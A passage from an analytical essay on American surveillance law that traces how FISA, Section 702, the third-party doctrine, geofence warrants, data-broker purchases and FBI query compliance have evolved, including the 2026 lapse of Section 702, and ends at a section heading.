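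The 1978 definitions had also left gaps in the protection of Americans. Kris notes that after FISA passed, the NSA could still collect Americans' international calls in bulk from satellite signals, or from cables in Canada or under the ocean, as long as it did not target particular Americans in the United States. Congress intended to fill those gaps with later legislation but never did.

The executive branch acted before Congress changed the law. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, traced the history in its 2014 report on Section 702. In October 2001 President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect certain international communications inside the United States without court orders. He renewed the authorisation every 30 to 60 days until 2007, even after *The New York Times* exposed the programme in December 2005. In January 2007 the government persuaded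 a judge of the FISA court, the secret court that oversees this surveillance, to approve the collection. In May another judge let the programme continue but required the court, rather than the agencies, to find probable cause for the foreign phone numbers and e-mail addresses.

Intelligence officials told Congress that the new conditions were making them miss information. In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary law that excluded surveillance "directed at" a person reasonably believed to be abroad from the definition of electronic surveillance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 110-55, the Protect America Act of 2007*. In Kris's view this did more than restore the 1978 position, because it also let agencies intercept calls between America and other countries on wires inside the United States without an order. In July 2008 Congress passed a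 longer-lasting replacement, which contained Section 702 and which Congress has had to renew periodically.

The new law removed the step that had limited the number of targets. For an ordinary FISA order, a judge must find probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of Title VII of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* explains that Section 702 has no such requirement. In 2006, the government filed 2,181 FISA applications, and the director of national intelligence said that preparing one for a single phone number took 200 hours. In 2025, Section 702 had about 349,800 targets, according to official figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Applications and targets are different units, so the numbers don't give an exact growth rate, but they show how much the paperwork had limited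 the programme. Michigan Public (2026) reported a government estimate that Section 702 contributes to over three-fifths of the president's daily briefing.

The power has also outlasted the statutes that authorized it. When the temporary law expired in 2008, Yahoo refused to obey an order issued under it, but the FISA court ruled that the order was still valid. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, cites that precedent to explain why collection can continue until March 2027 despite this year's lapse.

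Congress has also had to update Section 702's definitions. The FISA court narrowly interpreted the term for companies that must cooperate, which left out intermediaries that had emerged in recent years. Congress widened the term in 2024. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, critics feared officials would use the new wording against small businesses, while the Justice Department promised to apply it only to the kinds of service the court had excluded.

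### Records that companies hold

The Supreme Court created another gap in the 1970s. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), it ruled that bank customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their cheques and deposit slips, because they hand them to the bank voluntarily. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dials, which the phone company needs to connect the call. This rule, known as the third-party doctrine, exposed relatively little information when companies kept relatively few records about their customers.

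The Stored Communications Act of 1986 required police to get a warrant for e-mail that a provider had stored for 180 days or less, but let them get older messages with a subpoena or a weaker court order. Storage was expensive then, and lawmakers assumed that people who left mail on a server for half a year had abandoned it. As storage got cheaper, people began keeping years of mail online, and the assumption no longer held. In 2010 a federal appeals court covering four states ruled that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for the contents of e-mail whatever its age. The House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to remove the 180-day rule, but the Senate didn't pass the bill.

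Records about a communication had less protection than its contents. From 1994, police could get them with a court order based on specific facts showing that the records were relevant to an investigation, a lower standard than probable cause. As mobile phones spread, the records came to include which masts each phone had connected to, and therefore roughly where its owner had been. Officers investigating a series of Radio Shack robberies used such an order to get Timothy Carpenter's location records from his phone company, which had logged his position an average of 101 times a day. The records placed him near the scenes of the robberies.

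In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that getting seven days of these records was a search. It declined to apply the third-party doctrine because location records reveal far more about a person's life than dialled numbers do, and because people don't really choose to share them, since it is hard to live normally without a phone. By then, police had been able to get such records under the weaker standard for 24 years.

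The decision left open whether a shorter period would also count, and police were already using a technique that covered only a few hours, the geofence warrant. It starts with a place instead of a suspect. Investigators draw a circle around a crime scene and require a technology company to identify the phones that were inside it. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Chatrie*, Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

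Okello Chatrie's case began in 2019, when a man robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000. Police drew a circle with a 150-metre radius and obtained a warrant for data from Location History, a Google service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users who had been in the circle within half an hour of the robbery. It then supplied two hours of movements, inside and outside the circle, for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Chatrie. Justice Jackson pointed out in a separate opinion that the officers had first asked for further data on all 19 and shortened the list only because Google insisted.

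On 29 June 2026, six of the nine justices agreed that the police had carried out a search. The government had argued that two hours of data revealed too little to count as a search. Kagan answered that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that officers were choosing those two hours from a database of everything the service had recorded. She also rejected the argument that users had volunteered the data by switching the service on, since almost everything people do on a phone involves a similar step. The Court didn't decide whether the warrant was valid, and sent that question back to the appeals court.

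The gap for geofence searches had lasted ten years, and Google had largely closed it before the justices did. Google was the only company known to have complied with geofence warrants, and in July 2025 it started storing Location History on users' devices instead of its servers. It says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Google's change stopped the searches by removing the database, whereas the ruling limits how police can obtain location records from any company that still holds them.

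### Data the government buys

The Stored Communications Act bars phone and internet companies from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, with some exceptions. It does not bar them from selling the records to private buyers, and it doesn't cover most data brokers, which collect and resell personal information. An agency that would need a court order to get location records from a phone company can therefore buy similar records from a broker, a practice called commercial data purchase.

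The intelligence agencies' own advisers completed a report in January 2022, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released in June 2023. They found that the agencies were buying large amounts of commercial data about nearly everyone, and that much of it was as sensitive as information the agencies could once have obtained only by targeting a particular person, if at all. They also warned that buyers can often identify the people in the data even when a broker has removed their names. The agencies had no complete list of what they had bought, and the advisers urged them to compile one.

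*Carpenter* has not stopped the purchases. Kerr, whose case for use restrictions appeared earlier, argued in a 2025 book that buying data is not a search, because the company that holds it can consent. He compared the company to someone who shares an apartment with a suspect and lets the police in. In his review of the book, Tokson replies that a broker is more like a landlord, who doesn't live in the apartment and generally can't consent to a search of it. Tokson's analogy seems closer, since a broker has no privacy of its own at stake in the records. *Chatrie* slightly supports his view, because Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy by sharing data with a company in the ordinary course of using a phone, but that case involved a warrant rather than a sale.

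Kerr also saw no urgent need for courts to act, because few cases had involved purchased data. Tokson answers that agencies deliberately keep their purchases out of court documents, and that some sellers' contracts forbid agencies to mention the data in legal proceedings. The small number of cases is therefore weak evidence that the practice is rare or harmless. Secrecy also makes courts slower to fix the problem, because a defendant can't challenge a purchase he doesn't know about.

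Congress has repeatedly come close to restricting government purchases of personal data from brokers. In 2023 the House added a ban to the annual defence bill without opposition, and it later passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act with votes from both parties, according to a letter from the Congressional Hispanic Caucus. Neither became law. Two bills now before Congress would address the problem, according to *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now*, from the watchdog group POGO: the SAFE Act and the Government Surveillance Reform Act. The latter would ban federal law enforcement from buying personal data from brokers, according to *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Wyden's office. It would also reverse the 2024 expansion of Section 702's definition of a provider.

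Progress on both depends on the dispute over Section 702. In April the House voted 235 to 191 for an extension that critics said contained "no meaningful reforms", Common Dreams reported. The Senate declined to take up that three-year bill and passed a 45-day extension instead, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Democrats' win in the midterm elections gave supporters of the programme reason to hurry. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, predicting "a very different 702" if Congress waited until next year. More than 25 civil society groups have asked for any renewal to end data purchases as well, a gap that is still open eight years after *Carpenter*.

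### What happens when surveillance gets cheap?

Police have always been free to follow someone through public streets, but for most of history they rarely did so for long because it took many officers. In 1983 the Supreme Court allowed police to use a beeper, a simple radio transmitter, to help them follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court added that different principles might apply if technology made much wider surveillance possible. Twenty-nine years later, in *United States v. Jones* (2012), which involved a GPS tracker on a car, five justices agreed that long-term tracking was a search.

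*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, an essay by Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani that the Yale Law Journal published online in 2014, estimated that a team following a suspect covertly by car cost about $275 an hour. Over 28 days, a GPS device cost about 36 cents an hour, and tracking a phone through Sprint, the cheapest carrier, cost about 4 cents. Following someone around the clock for those 28 days would cost $184,800 by car and about $30 by phone, so the cost of following one person by car would cover tracking more than 6,000 phones. Bankston and Soltani suggested that a new method should raise constitutional concerns if it costs a tenth as much as the old one. Judges have not adopted that test, but the *Carpenter* majority relied on the fact that pursuit had once been "difficult and costly".

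These figures leave out the cost of reading the data and connecting it with other records, which AI is now reducing. Suppose an agency lawfully holds a million messages of 200 words each. An analyst reading 250 words a minute would need about 13,300 hours, or more than six years of full-time work, which would cost about $667,000 at $50 an hour. At $1 per million tokens (the pieces of words that models process), a language model could read them all for about $260. These prices are assumptions, and a model would make mistakes that an analyst wouldn't. But even if the model's true cost were 100 times higher, it would be about $26,000, still far less than the analyst's.

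AI can also join records. A broker's location file may list phones by number only, but the address where a phone spends each night and the office where it spends each weekday usually identify its owner. An analyst can identify one owner this way in a few minutes, while a program can do it for every phone in the file and then add purchases, social media posts and photographs. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warned that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a powerful surveillance tool that it could use to monitor Americans. Rep. Lofgren's office, summarising the Government Surveillance Reform Act, argues that AI and commercial data sales have outpaced legal protections. ARI, an AI policy group, supports the bill partly for this reason.

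*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* don't clearly solve this problem, because both concern how police get data. If an agency already holds records lawfully, it can usually analyse them with a better tool without asking a judge again. In *Somebody's Tracking Me*, Cavanaugh proposes that courts treat the use of stored data for facial recognition tracking as itself a search, and interprets *Carpenter* as a step in that direction. This resembles Lipman's proposal for old traffic cameras. The Supreme Court has not yet held that using stored data in this way is itself a search.

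Even where a rule still requires a judge's approval, the judge may not know what technology produced the evidence. Tokson describes how police in Georgia jailed Randal Reid for six days over purses stolen in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. A facial recognition system had matched him by mistake. The detective who applied for the arrest warrant did not mention the system and told the judge that the identification came from "a credible source".

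### How long did the repairs take?

The table measures each gap from the year it opened to the first substantial repair. The starting years are partly a matter of judgment.

| Old rule | What opened the gap | Repair | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search means trespass | *Olmstead* allows wiretaps, 1928 | *Katz*, 1967 | 39 years |
| FISA treats wire and radio differently | Transatlantic fibre, 1988 | Protect America Act, 2007 | 19 years |
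| No warrant for e-mail over 180 days old | Stored Communications Act, 1986 | Appeals court ruling, 2010 | 24 years |
| Police may follow people in public | Beeper ruling, 1983 | *Jones*, 2012 | 29 years |
| Weaker order for phone location records | 1994 standard | *Carpenter*, 2018 | 24 years |
| *Carpenter* leaves short periods open | First geofence warrant, 2016 | *Chatrie*, 2026 | 10 years |
| Court order needed to compel records | Purchases avoid *Carpenter*, 2018 | None | 8 years so far |

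FISA is unusual here because technology had made the rule stricter on the agencies. The 19 years are also misleading, because Congress acted three months after the FISA court imposed tighter conditions in May 2007. Congress then took only about two years to widen the definition of a provider after the court had narrowed it. When technology left the public unprotected, repairs generally took decades. Two cases are too few to establish that Congress acts faster for agencies than for the public, but there is a plausible reason it would. An agency knows immediately when a rule gets in its way and can ask Congress to change it, whereas people under secret surveillance usually don't know they have lost any protection.

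The table also makes the law look weaker than it is, because it lists only rules that failed. The Wiretap Act has lasted much better. Police who want to listen to a phone call as it happens still need the kind of court order that Congress created in 1968, with the same tests of probable cause and necessity. Congress regulated interception, whatever device was used. It also had judges review wiretaps before they began and excluded evidence gathered in violation of the rules.

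That success has limits. Congress had to amend the Act in 1986 to cover electronic messages and mobile calls. More importantly, police can now learn much of what they want from stored messages and location records, which the Act's strict rules do not cover. The rules on live interception can therefore stay strict while a growing share of surveillance falls outside them.

Broad wording also seems to have aged better than detailed definitions. The Fourth Amendment's ban on "unreasonable searches" dates from 1791, and judges have applied it to phone booths, thermal cameras and Google's servers. FISA's distinction between wire and radio was out of date within about a decade, and only Congress could change it. But broad wording doesn't require judges to adapt a rule, and they can do so only when a suitable case reaches them. The Supreme Court allowed warrantless eavesdropping on phone calls in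 *Olmstead* before ruling against it under the same words in *Katz*. With detailed wording, officers at least know in advance what they may do.

### Do courts restore the old balance?

Kerr is more optimistic about the courts. He argues that judges respond to new technology by trying to restore the earlier balance between the police and the public, a theory he calls equilibrium-adjustment. They tighten the rules when a new tool greatly increases government power, and can loosen them when technology helps criminals hide. On this view, courts adjusted the rules to the telephone in *Katz* and to the mobile phone in *Carpenter*, and the gaps in protection tend to be temporary.

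Tokson objects that the theory is "virtually unfalsifiable". If a court applies an old rule to a new technology, Kerr can say that the change was too small to need an adjustment, and if it writes a new rule, he can say that it was adjusting. The theory therefore can't predict which a court will do. Even Kerr, who presents *Carpenter* as a leading example of equilibrium-adjustment, thinks the Court got it wrong, because the location records were not precise enough to justify a new rule. He also thought that police needed no warrant for geofence data, a view the U.S. Supreme Court has since rejected.

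Tokson's criticism of Kerr's theory is convincing about prediction. The Court extended protection in 1967, 2012, 2018 and 2026, which gives Kerr some support on the general direction. But his theory sets no deadline for restoring the earlier balance, and that balance can be hard to identify. For example, the Bush administration claimed to be restoring an original balance when it asked Congress to change FISA, but Kris's figures on undersea cables showed that it had described the starting point wrongly.

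Tokson would have courts weigh privacy against the needs of the police without first looking for a comparison in the physical world. He suggests that judges could supervise cheap methods that cover whole populations, such as networks of cameras with facial recognition, without always requiring a warrant. This would let courts act before a system becomes intrusive enough to count as a search under *Carpenter*. It would also give judges more discretion, which he criticises in Kerr's approach.

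When courts are late to update surveillance limits for a new technology, the ruling may do little for the person whose case led to it. Courts can admit evidence from an unconstitutional search if the officers reasonably believed it was legal, which is more likely while the law on a new technology is unsettled. The trial judge in Chatrie's case decided that the geofence warrant violated the Fourth Amendment but still allowed prosecutors to use the data. The Supreme Court left the question of whether they could use it to the appeals court, so Chatrie could win the argument about searches and still face the same evidence.

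## Do limits on surveillance survive pressure from the agencies they bind?

A rule can also fail without any change in technology, because the agency it binds exceeds its limits. In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church documented decades of such violations by American intelligence agencies. The NSA ran two of the programmes the committee exposed.

From 1945 to 1975, the NSA and its Army predecessor ran a program called SHAMROCK, which obtained copies of international telegrams from the three main American telegraph companies. Company executives feared that handing over the messages was illegal. In 1947 the defence secretary, James Forrestal, assured them that the government would protect them from prosecution. By the early 1970s analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month.

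MINARET was a watch list of names that analysts looked for in intercepted messages. It began in the early 1960s with narrow categories, such as Americans travelling to Cuba. From 1967 the Army, the FBI and the CIA added opponents of the Vietnam War and civil-rights leaders, supposedly to find out whether foreign governments were backing them. Other officials added suspected drug dealers. By 1973 the list had included about 1,650 Americans, among them Martin Luther King, Muhammad Ali and Senator Church, and no judge had approved any of the names. This is the kind of purpose drift Kerr imagined for his subway system.

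Congress responded with FISA in 1978. The agencies' own lawyers and managers had been the main check on both programmes, so the act added a court, and each chamber of Congress set up a committee to oversee intelligence.

### The phone-records programme

President Bush's secret authorisation of October 2001 also let the NSA collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The records showed which number had called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. In 2006 the FISA court began supervising the programme under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed the FBI to obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The Justice Department argued that practically every call record in the country was relevant, because analysts could not know in advance which would lead to a terrorist. The court accepted this argument in secret, with no lawyer arguing the other side,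 and did not publish a full explanation until 2013.

In return, the court allowed analysts to look up a phone number only if there was a reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, that it was connected to certain terrorist groups. This was close to the arrangement Kerr recommends, with wide collection and strict limits on what officials do with the data afterwards.

In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers told the court that the NSA had been breaking the search limit since 2006. Each day the agency automatically compared new records with an alert list of phone numbers. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers then on the list had passed the suspicion test. Judge Reggie Walton wrote in March that this part of the system had "never functioned effectively". The NSA said that nobody there had fully understood how the programme worked technically. Walton made the agency get the court's approval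 for each search, except in emergencies. After about six months, the court let NSA officials approve searches again.

The public did not know about the NSA's bulk collection of phone records until June 2013, when *The Guardian* published a court order leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that section 215 of the Patriot Act did not authorise the programme. It also found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. From 2014 the government required a judge's approval before each search of the records. *How a Chain Link Fence Can Protect Privacy* (Laperruque and Onek, 2016) found no evidence that this requirement had hindered the NSA's work.

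A federal appeals court rejected the government's reading of "relevant" in May 2015, and the following month Congress passed a law ending bulk collection. Under the new law, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to request those linked to a particular number. The earlier limit on searches had failed for almost three years before the surveillance court learned of it. The limit seems to have worked better once judges approved searches one at a time, but by then the programme was close to ending.

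### How Section 702 works

Section 702 also combines broad collection with rules on later use, and its public record is much longer. Suppose the NSA wants to read the email of an arms broker in Istanbul who may be selling missile parts.

Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence ask the FISA court to approve the categories of intelligence they want and the procedures for collecting and handling it. The judge never sees the names of individual targets. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence lists four approved categories: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, drug trafficking. The court first rejected the drug category because the NSA and CIA procedures did not spell out a stricter test for information about Americans, and approved it after the government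 amended them. Congress had made the new category possible in 2024 by adding drugs to FISA's definition of foreign intelligence, which shows that the permitted purposes of surveillance can expand through open legislation as well as by stealth.

**Targeting.** An NSA analyst explains in writing why the broker is probably a foreigner, probably abroad and likely to have information in an approved category. The analyst can then select the broker's e-mail address for collection. The Justice Department reviews every NSA targeting decision afterwards. According to ODNI, the number of targets rose by 20% in 2025. That year the agencies had only 606 targets under the parts of FISA that require a judge to find probable cause for each one.

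The government collects the broker's messages from his e-mail provider, an American company. The messages include his correspondence with a shipping clerk in Ohio, whom the government could not have targeted under Section 702 because she is American.

**Minimisation.** If the NSA writes a report about the deal, it normally replaces the clerk's name with a phrase such as "a U.S. person". Officials who receive the report can ask for the name if they need it. The NSA revealed 24,487 identities on request in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report on attempted cyberattacks against American infrastructure.

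Months later, an FBI agent investigating the clerk queries the bureau's database for the clerk's e-mail address. The agent must be looking for foreign intelligence, must have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and must design the search to avoid retrieving other material. No judge has to approve the search. The FBI receives only the communications of targets connected to its full national security investigations. In 2025, those were about 3% of all targets, or roughly 10,600.

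Most of the dispute over Section 702 concerns this last step. Laperruque and Onek accepted that requiring a warrant for every foreign target may be impractical, but argued that a judge should approve any later search of the collected data for an American's messages. They also objected that the FBI could use the data to open an investigation into any federal crime, including tax fraud or drug possession. The intelligence director's office had said that the intercepts would be used as evidence in court only for national security cases and certain serious crimes, but that limit didn't cover investigations. They wanted a "chain-link fence" that would let agencies share information about threats but keep foreign surveillance out of ordinary policing.

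### The FBI's improper searches

For several years the Justice Department's National Security Division, whose lawyers check the FBI's searches, found no significant problems, but from about 2016 it found many, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). Some agents were vetting people by searching the data for anything damaging, with no particular reason to expect foreign intelligence about each person. A tool called a batch job multiplied the mistakes by letting an agent run a long list of names under one justification.

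In October 2018 the FISA court ruled that the FBI's search procedures, as the bureau carried them out, violated Section 702 and the Fourth Amendment. The CIA and the NSA already required staff to write down why a search for an American was justified, but the FBI did not. The bureau began asking for reasons in 2019, but agents could choose one from a menu. The court later doubted that a menu choice amounted to a statement of facts, and in late 2021 the FBI made agents write their own reasons.

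Meanwhile the violations continued. In 2020 and 2021, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, agents improperly searched for:

- people arrested during the protests of summer 2020
- suspects in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021
- members of Congress
- more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign

The analyst who searched for the donors said that foreigners were trying to influence the campaign. Justice Department lawyers later decided that only eight of the search terms were connected closely enough to foreign influence to justify a search. A wiki article, *FBI Section 702 query violations*, reports more than 20,000 searches about groups suspected of involvement in the Capitol attack.

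The FBI also ignored a limit that Congress wrote for it. From 2018 the law required agents to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches made only to find evidence of a crime. By September 2021 the FBI had never applied for one, although the Justice Department had reported several violations to the court. When the government reported that the FBI had made no crime-only searches for information about Americans in three months, the court wrote that this "strains credulity".

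One cause was that the FBI and its overseers disagreed about the rule. *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022), from the privacy group EPIC, describes an earlier inspector general's report in which a senior Justice Department official said the FBI misunderstood the search standard and so applied it too broadly. The court called the FBI's interpretation "unreasonably lenient". Poor communication between the FBI and the department also delayed reports to the court. An agency under pressure to find threats will tend to resolve doubts about a rule in its own favour.

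### The rules that changed the numbers

Until 2021 the FBI's systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the agent excluded it. The bureau had chosen this default so that agents would not overlook a threat, but as a result many agents searched foreign intelligence without knowing it. In summer 2021 the FBI reversed the default and required agents to get a lawyer's approval for batch jobs of 100 or more searches. In 2022 it added approval rules for searches about politicians, journalists and religious groups. In 2023 it introduced penalties for repeated negligence and removed Section 702 data from a system that let agents search many databases at once.

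The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 made most of these rules law, including the new default. It went further by requiring a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American, except when a life may be at risk. The FBI has so far allowed only lawyers to give this approval. The act also required the Justice Department to audit all of these searches within 180 days. It banned nearly all searches made only to find evidence of a crime, which met part of the objection that Laperruque and Onek had raised eight years earlier.

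The table combines figures from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General and ODNI on the FBI's searches for Americans. Each year runs from December to November.

| Year ending in November | Searches for Americans | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Section 702 data included by default |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Huge batch jobs in one cyberattack case; default reversed in summer |
| 2022 | 119,383 | First full year of the new default |
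| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for negligence; lawyers approve all batch jobs |
| 2024 | 5,518 | New law requires approval of each search from April |
| 2025 | 7,413 | First full year under the new law |

These figures count each search term once, however many times agents used it. The FBI originally counted every search, including repeats, but it changed its method with the 2022 figures and recalculated the earlier years to match. *FBI Section 702 query violations* gives the totals under the original method as 3.4 million for 2021 and about 204,000 for 2022. The choice of method changes the totals, but they fall steeply either way.

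The count can also overstate how many Americans the FBI looked up. If an agent runs a batch of 50 names and one belongs to an American, the FBI counts 50 searches for Americans. One person may account for ten search terms, such as a passport number and several e-mail addresses. The count can also be too low, because it omits searches for Americans whom agents wrongly label as foreigners.

The total rose 34% from 2024 to 2025, which ODNI describes as a slight increase, but it was still 94% below the 2022 figure.

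### How much of the fall is better compliance?

Fewer searches mean fewer opportunities to break the rules, even if agents are no more careful. The share of searches that met the legal standard gives a rough measure of whether agents became more careful. FBI internal auditors found that 96% of a sample of searches from July 2021 to March 2022 met the standard. In the year after the 2024 law, Justice Department lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches for Americans and found that 99.3% did.

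The failure rate therefore fell from about 4% to 0.75%, a factor of about five. Over roughly the same period, the number of searches fell from 119,383 to 9,089, a factor of 13. If the earlier rate applied to all the searches in 2022, about 4,800 were improper, compared with 68 in the later year. Agents became more careful, but the drop in the number of searches contributed more to the decline in improper ones. The comparison is loose because the earlier sample included other FISA data and different people judged the two sets. The 9,089 searches also include repeats, so the real drop in volume was even larger.

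Nobody has properly studied why agents search less. Reversing the default certainly removed searches that nobody had meant to make, and losing those did no harm. Witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that paperwork, repeated questions from auditors and fear of punishment also discouraged agents from searching. Some agents spoke of "FISA jail". Several officials worried that the bureau could now miss a threat, although none of the interviewed agents who run searches said they were reluctant to do so. If agents are avoiding useful searches, that loss is a drawback of the rule, like the legitimate uses lost in the worked example.

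The recent errors look less serious than the old ones. Of the 68 searches that failed the standard, 37 contained typing mistakes, and 13 were too broad, mostly because the agent forgot to apply a limit that a lawyer had approved. Only 18 lacked enough facts to justify them. Another 49 searches met the standard but lacked the required approval. Counting every kind of breach, 98.6% of searches complied. A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives a later rate of 98.9%.

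### Searches that nobody counted

A feature in the FBI's main database shows how a compliance rate can miss violations. After opening a target's communications, an agent could list the people in contact with the target, pick one and read that person's messages. The software treated this as filtering results the agent already had, so it didn't require a reason or a lawyer's approval.

Justice Department lawyers learned of the filter in about August 2024 and concluded that each use was a new search under the law. Many of the people selected were probably Americans. The system kept no record of the selections, so nobody can say how many there were or whether they were justified. The lawyers thought most of these searches would have met the legal standard, since each narrowed an earlier search that had usually been proper. Searches for Americans would still have broken the rules on approval and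 record-keeping.

The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and restored it later that year with prompts and logging. The rebuilt filter records searches that the old one missed, so the published totals and the number of violations for earlier years are too low by an unknown amount. The change might also explain part of the increase in 2025.

Wrong labels are a smaller gap. The lawyers checked 10,667 searches that 18 field offices and one headquarters division had labelled as foreign, and found that 64 (0.6%) were really for Americans. Most of the 64 lacked the approval that the 2024 law requires.

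The DOJ Office of the Inspector General would not say that the FBI's problems were over. It had studied only one year, and it relied on the Justice Department's judgments instead of reviewing individual searches. The FBI's audit office had more than a dozen vacancies, and in March 2025 the bureau told its staff that it would abolish the office's director position. GAO (2026), Congress's auditor, also found a similar weakness in the FBI's preliminary inquiries, called assessments. The bureau relies on staff to report their own breaches and acknowledged that this probably misses some.

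The law's requirement to audit every search for an American was due to expire in April 2026. The FBI had told the inspector general that it would keep working with the Justice Department to review all of these searches. The public has little evidence about what has happened since. A fact sheet from EPIC (2026) links to a statement by Senator Ron Wyden on "major compliance problems" with Section 702. In April the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish the FISA court's March 2026 order within 15 days. The order was still unpublished on 4 December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

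### The agencies' defence

Officials say that most of the FBI's violations came from confusion and clumsy software, and the record largely supports them. A default setting caused many of the improper searches, and a single bad decision in a batch job could produce thousands. But the rules still failed to protect the privacy of people whose messages agents read by mistake. The searches for protesters and political donors are also hard to explain as accidents, because agents chose to search for those groups.

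The agencies also argue that the intelligence is too valuable to put at risk. ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports officials' claims that Section 702 has helped disrupt terrorist plots, yielded insight into ransomware attacks and contributed to the killing of al-Qaida's leader, Ayman al-Zawahri, in 2022. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quotes the Joint Chiefs of Staff as warning that losing it would "significantly impair U.S. security". These claims mostly concern foreign targets, so they support collection better than they support letting the FBI search the data for Americans without a warrant. Officials say a warrant for those searches is legally unnecessary and would be too cumbersome.

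The fall in searches weakens the complaint about workload. If judges had to approve every search term the FBI used, they would have reviewed about 20 a day in 2025, compared with more than 8,000 a day in 2021. A warrant rule might still block useful searches, such as those for victims of a foreign cyberattack, who aren't suspected of anything. ODNI counted 786 search terms that the FBI used mainly to protect the person searched for. Congress could exempt such cases.

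The agencies' best argument is that the violations came to light because the rules required officials to look for and report them. The FISA court's rules require the Justice Department to disclose every breach it discovers, which is how Judge Walton learned about the alert list in 2009 and how the court learned about the donors. SHAMROCK ran for 30 years without such a system.

However, the system is slow and depends on records that the agency itself keeps. Laperruque and Onek note that the FISA court did not know for years that the NSA's methods were picking up tens of thousands of purely domestic communications. The court required the FBI to fix its searches in 2018, but serious violations continued for about three more years, while the judges kept approving the programme and asking for improvements. The agency knows that a court will be reluctant to shut down a programme it believes protects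 lives.

### Who watches the agencies?

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had criticised the phone-records programme, is meant to examine surveillance from outside the agencies. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In 2023 its three Democratic appointees recommended that the FISA court approve the FBI's access to Americans' messages under Section 702, but its two Republicans disagreed.

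In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving one member. Without a quorum, the board could not open new investigations or issue reports as a full body. Two of the dismissed members sued. Judge Walton, who had written the 2009 opinion on phone records, ruled in May that the dismissals were unlawful, but an appeals court put his ruling on hold. The board continued some work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence cites a review the board released in September 2025, which concluded that the agencies had updated their privacy procedures as a presidential order required.

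Pressure on these limits can also come from the president, not just from agents impatient with paperwork. The president removed most of the people who could report independently on whether agencies obeyed the rules on searches, while the rules themselves remained as Congress had written them. The Justice Department's lawyers still check the FBI's searches, but they also work for the president.

### The lapse of June 2026

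Section 702 eventually lapsed, partly because lawmakers distrusted the people in charge. Congress had given the statute an expiry date to force itself to review the programme regularly. In early 2026 lawmakers kept it alive with short extensions while they argued about a warrant requirement. McDaniel reports that they were moving towards a three-year renewal with modest reforms when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for using his post against the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who usually support the agencies refused to renew the power under him. They evidently doubted that the existing limits would restrain a director who wanted to break them.

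All of Title VII of FISA, including Section 702, was automatically repealed on 12 June. Collection continues under the March certification, and the Brennan Center gives its end date as 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the old rules and the court's oversight still apply to this collection. A company that refuses to cooperate risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to McDaniel.

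After that date, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need an ordinary FISA order for each target. It could get orders for only a small fraction of its nearly 350,000 targets. On 6 June Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chair the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, urged the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order would resemble President Bush's authorisation of October 2001.

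Because collection has continued, the expiry date also creates less pressure for reform. In July, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that members of Congress who had warned of disaster in June were no longer in a hurry. It also noted that no court had yet tested whether this year's collection could continue after the statute expired, although the 2008 ruling against Yahoo on the earlier temporary law suggests that it can.

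In November the intelligence chiefs asked Congress to restore the power, and supporters tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* (2026) reported that opponents described this as a way to avoid a separate debate on warrants. Negotiators had not decided by 18 November, and the account published on 4 December reported no later decision.

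### Licence plates and immigration

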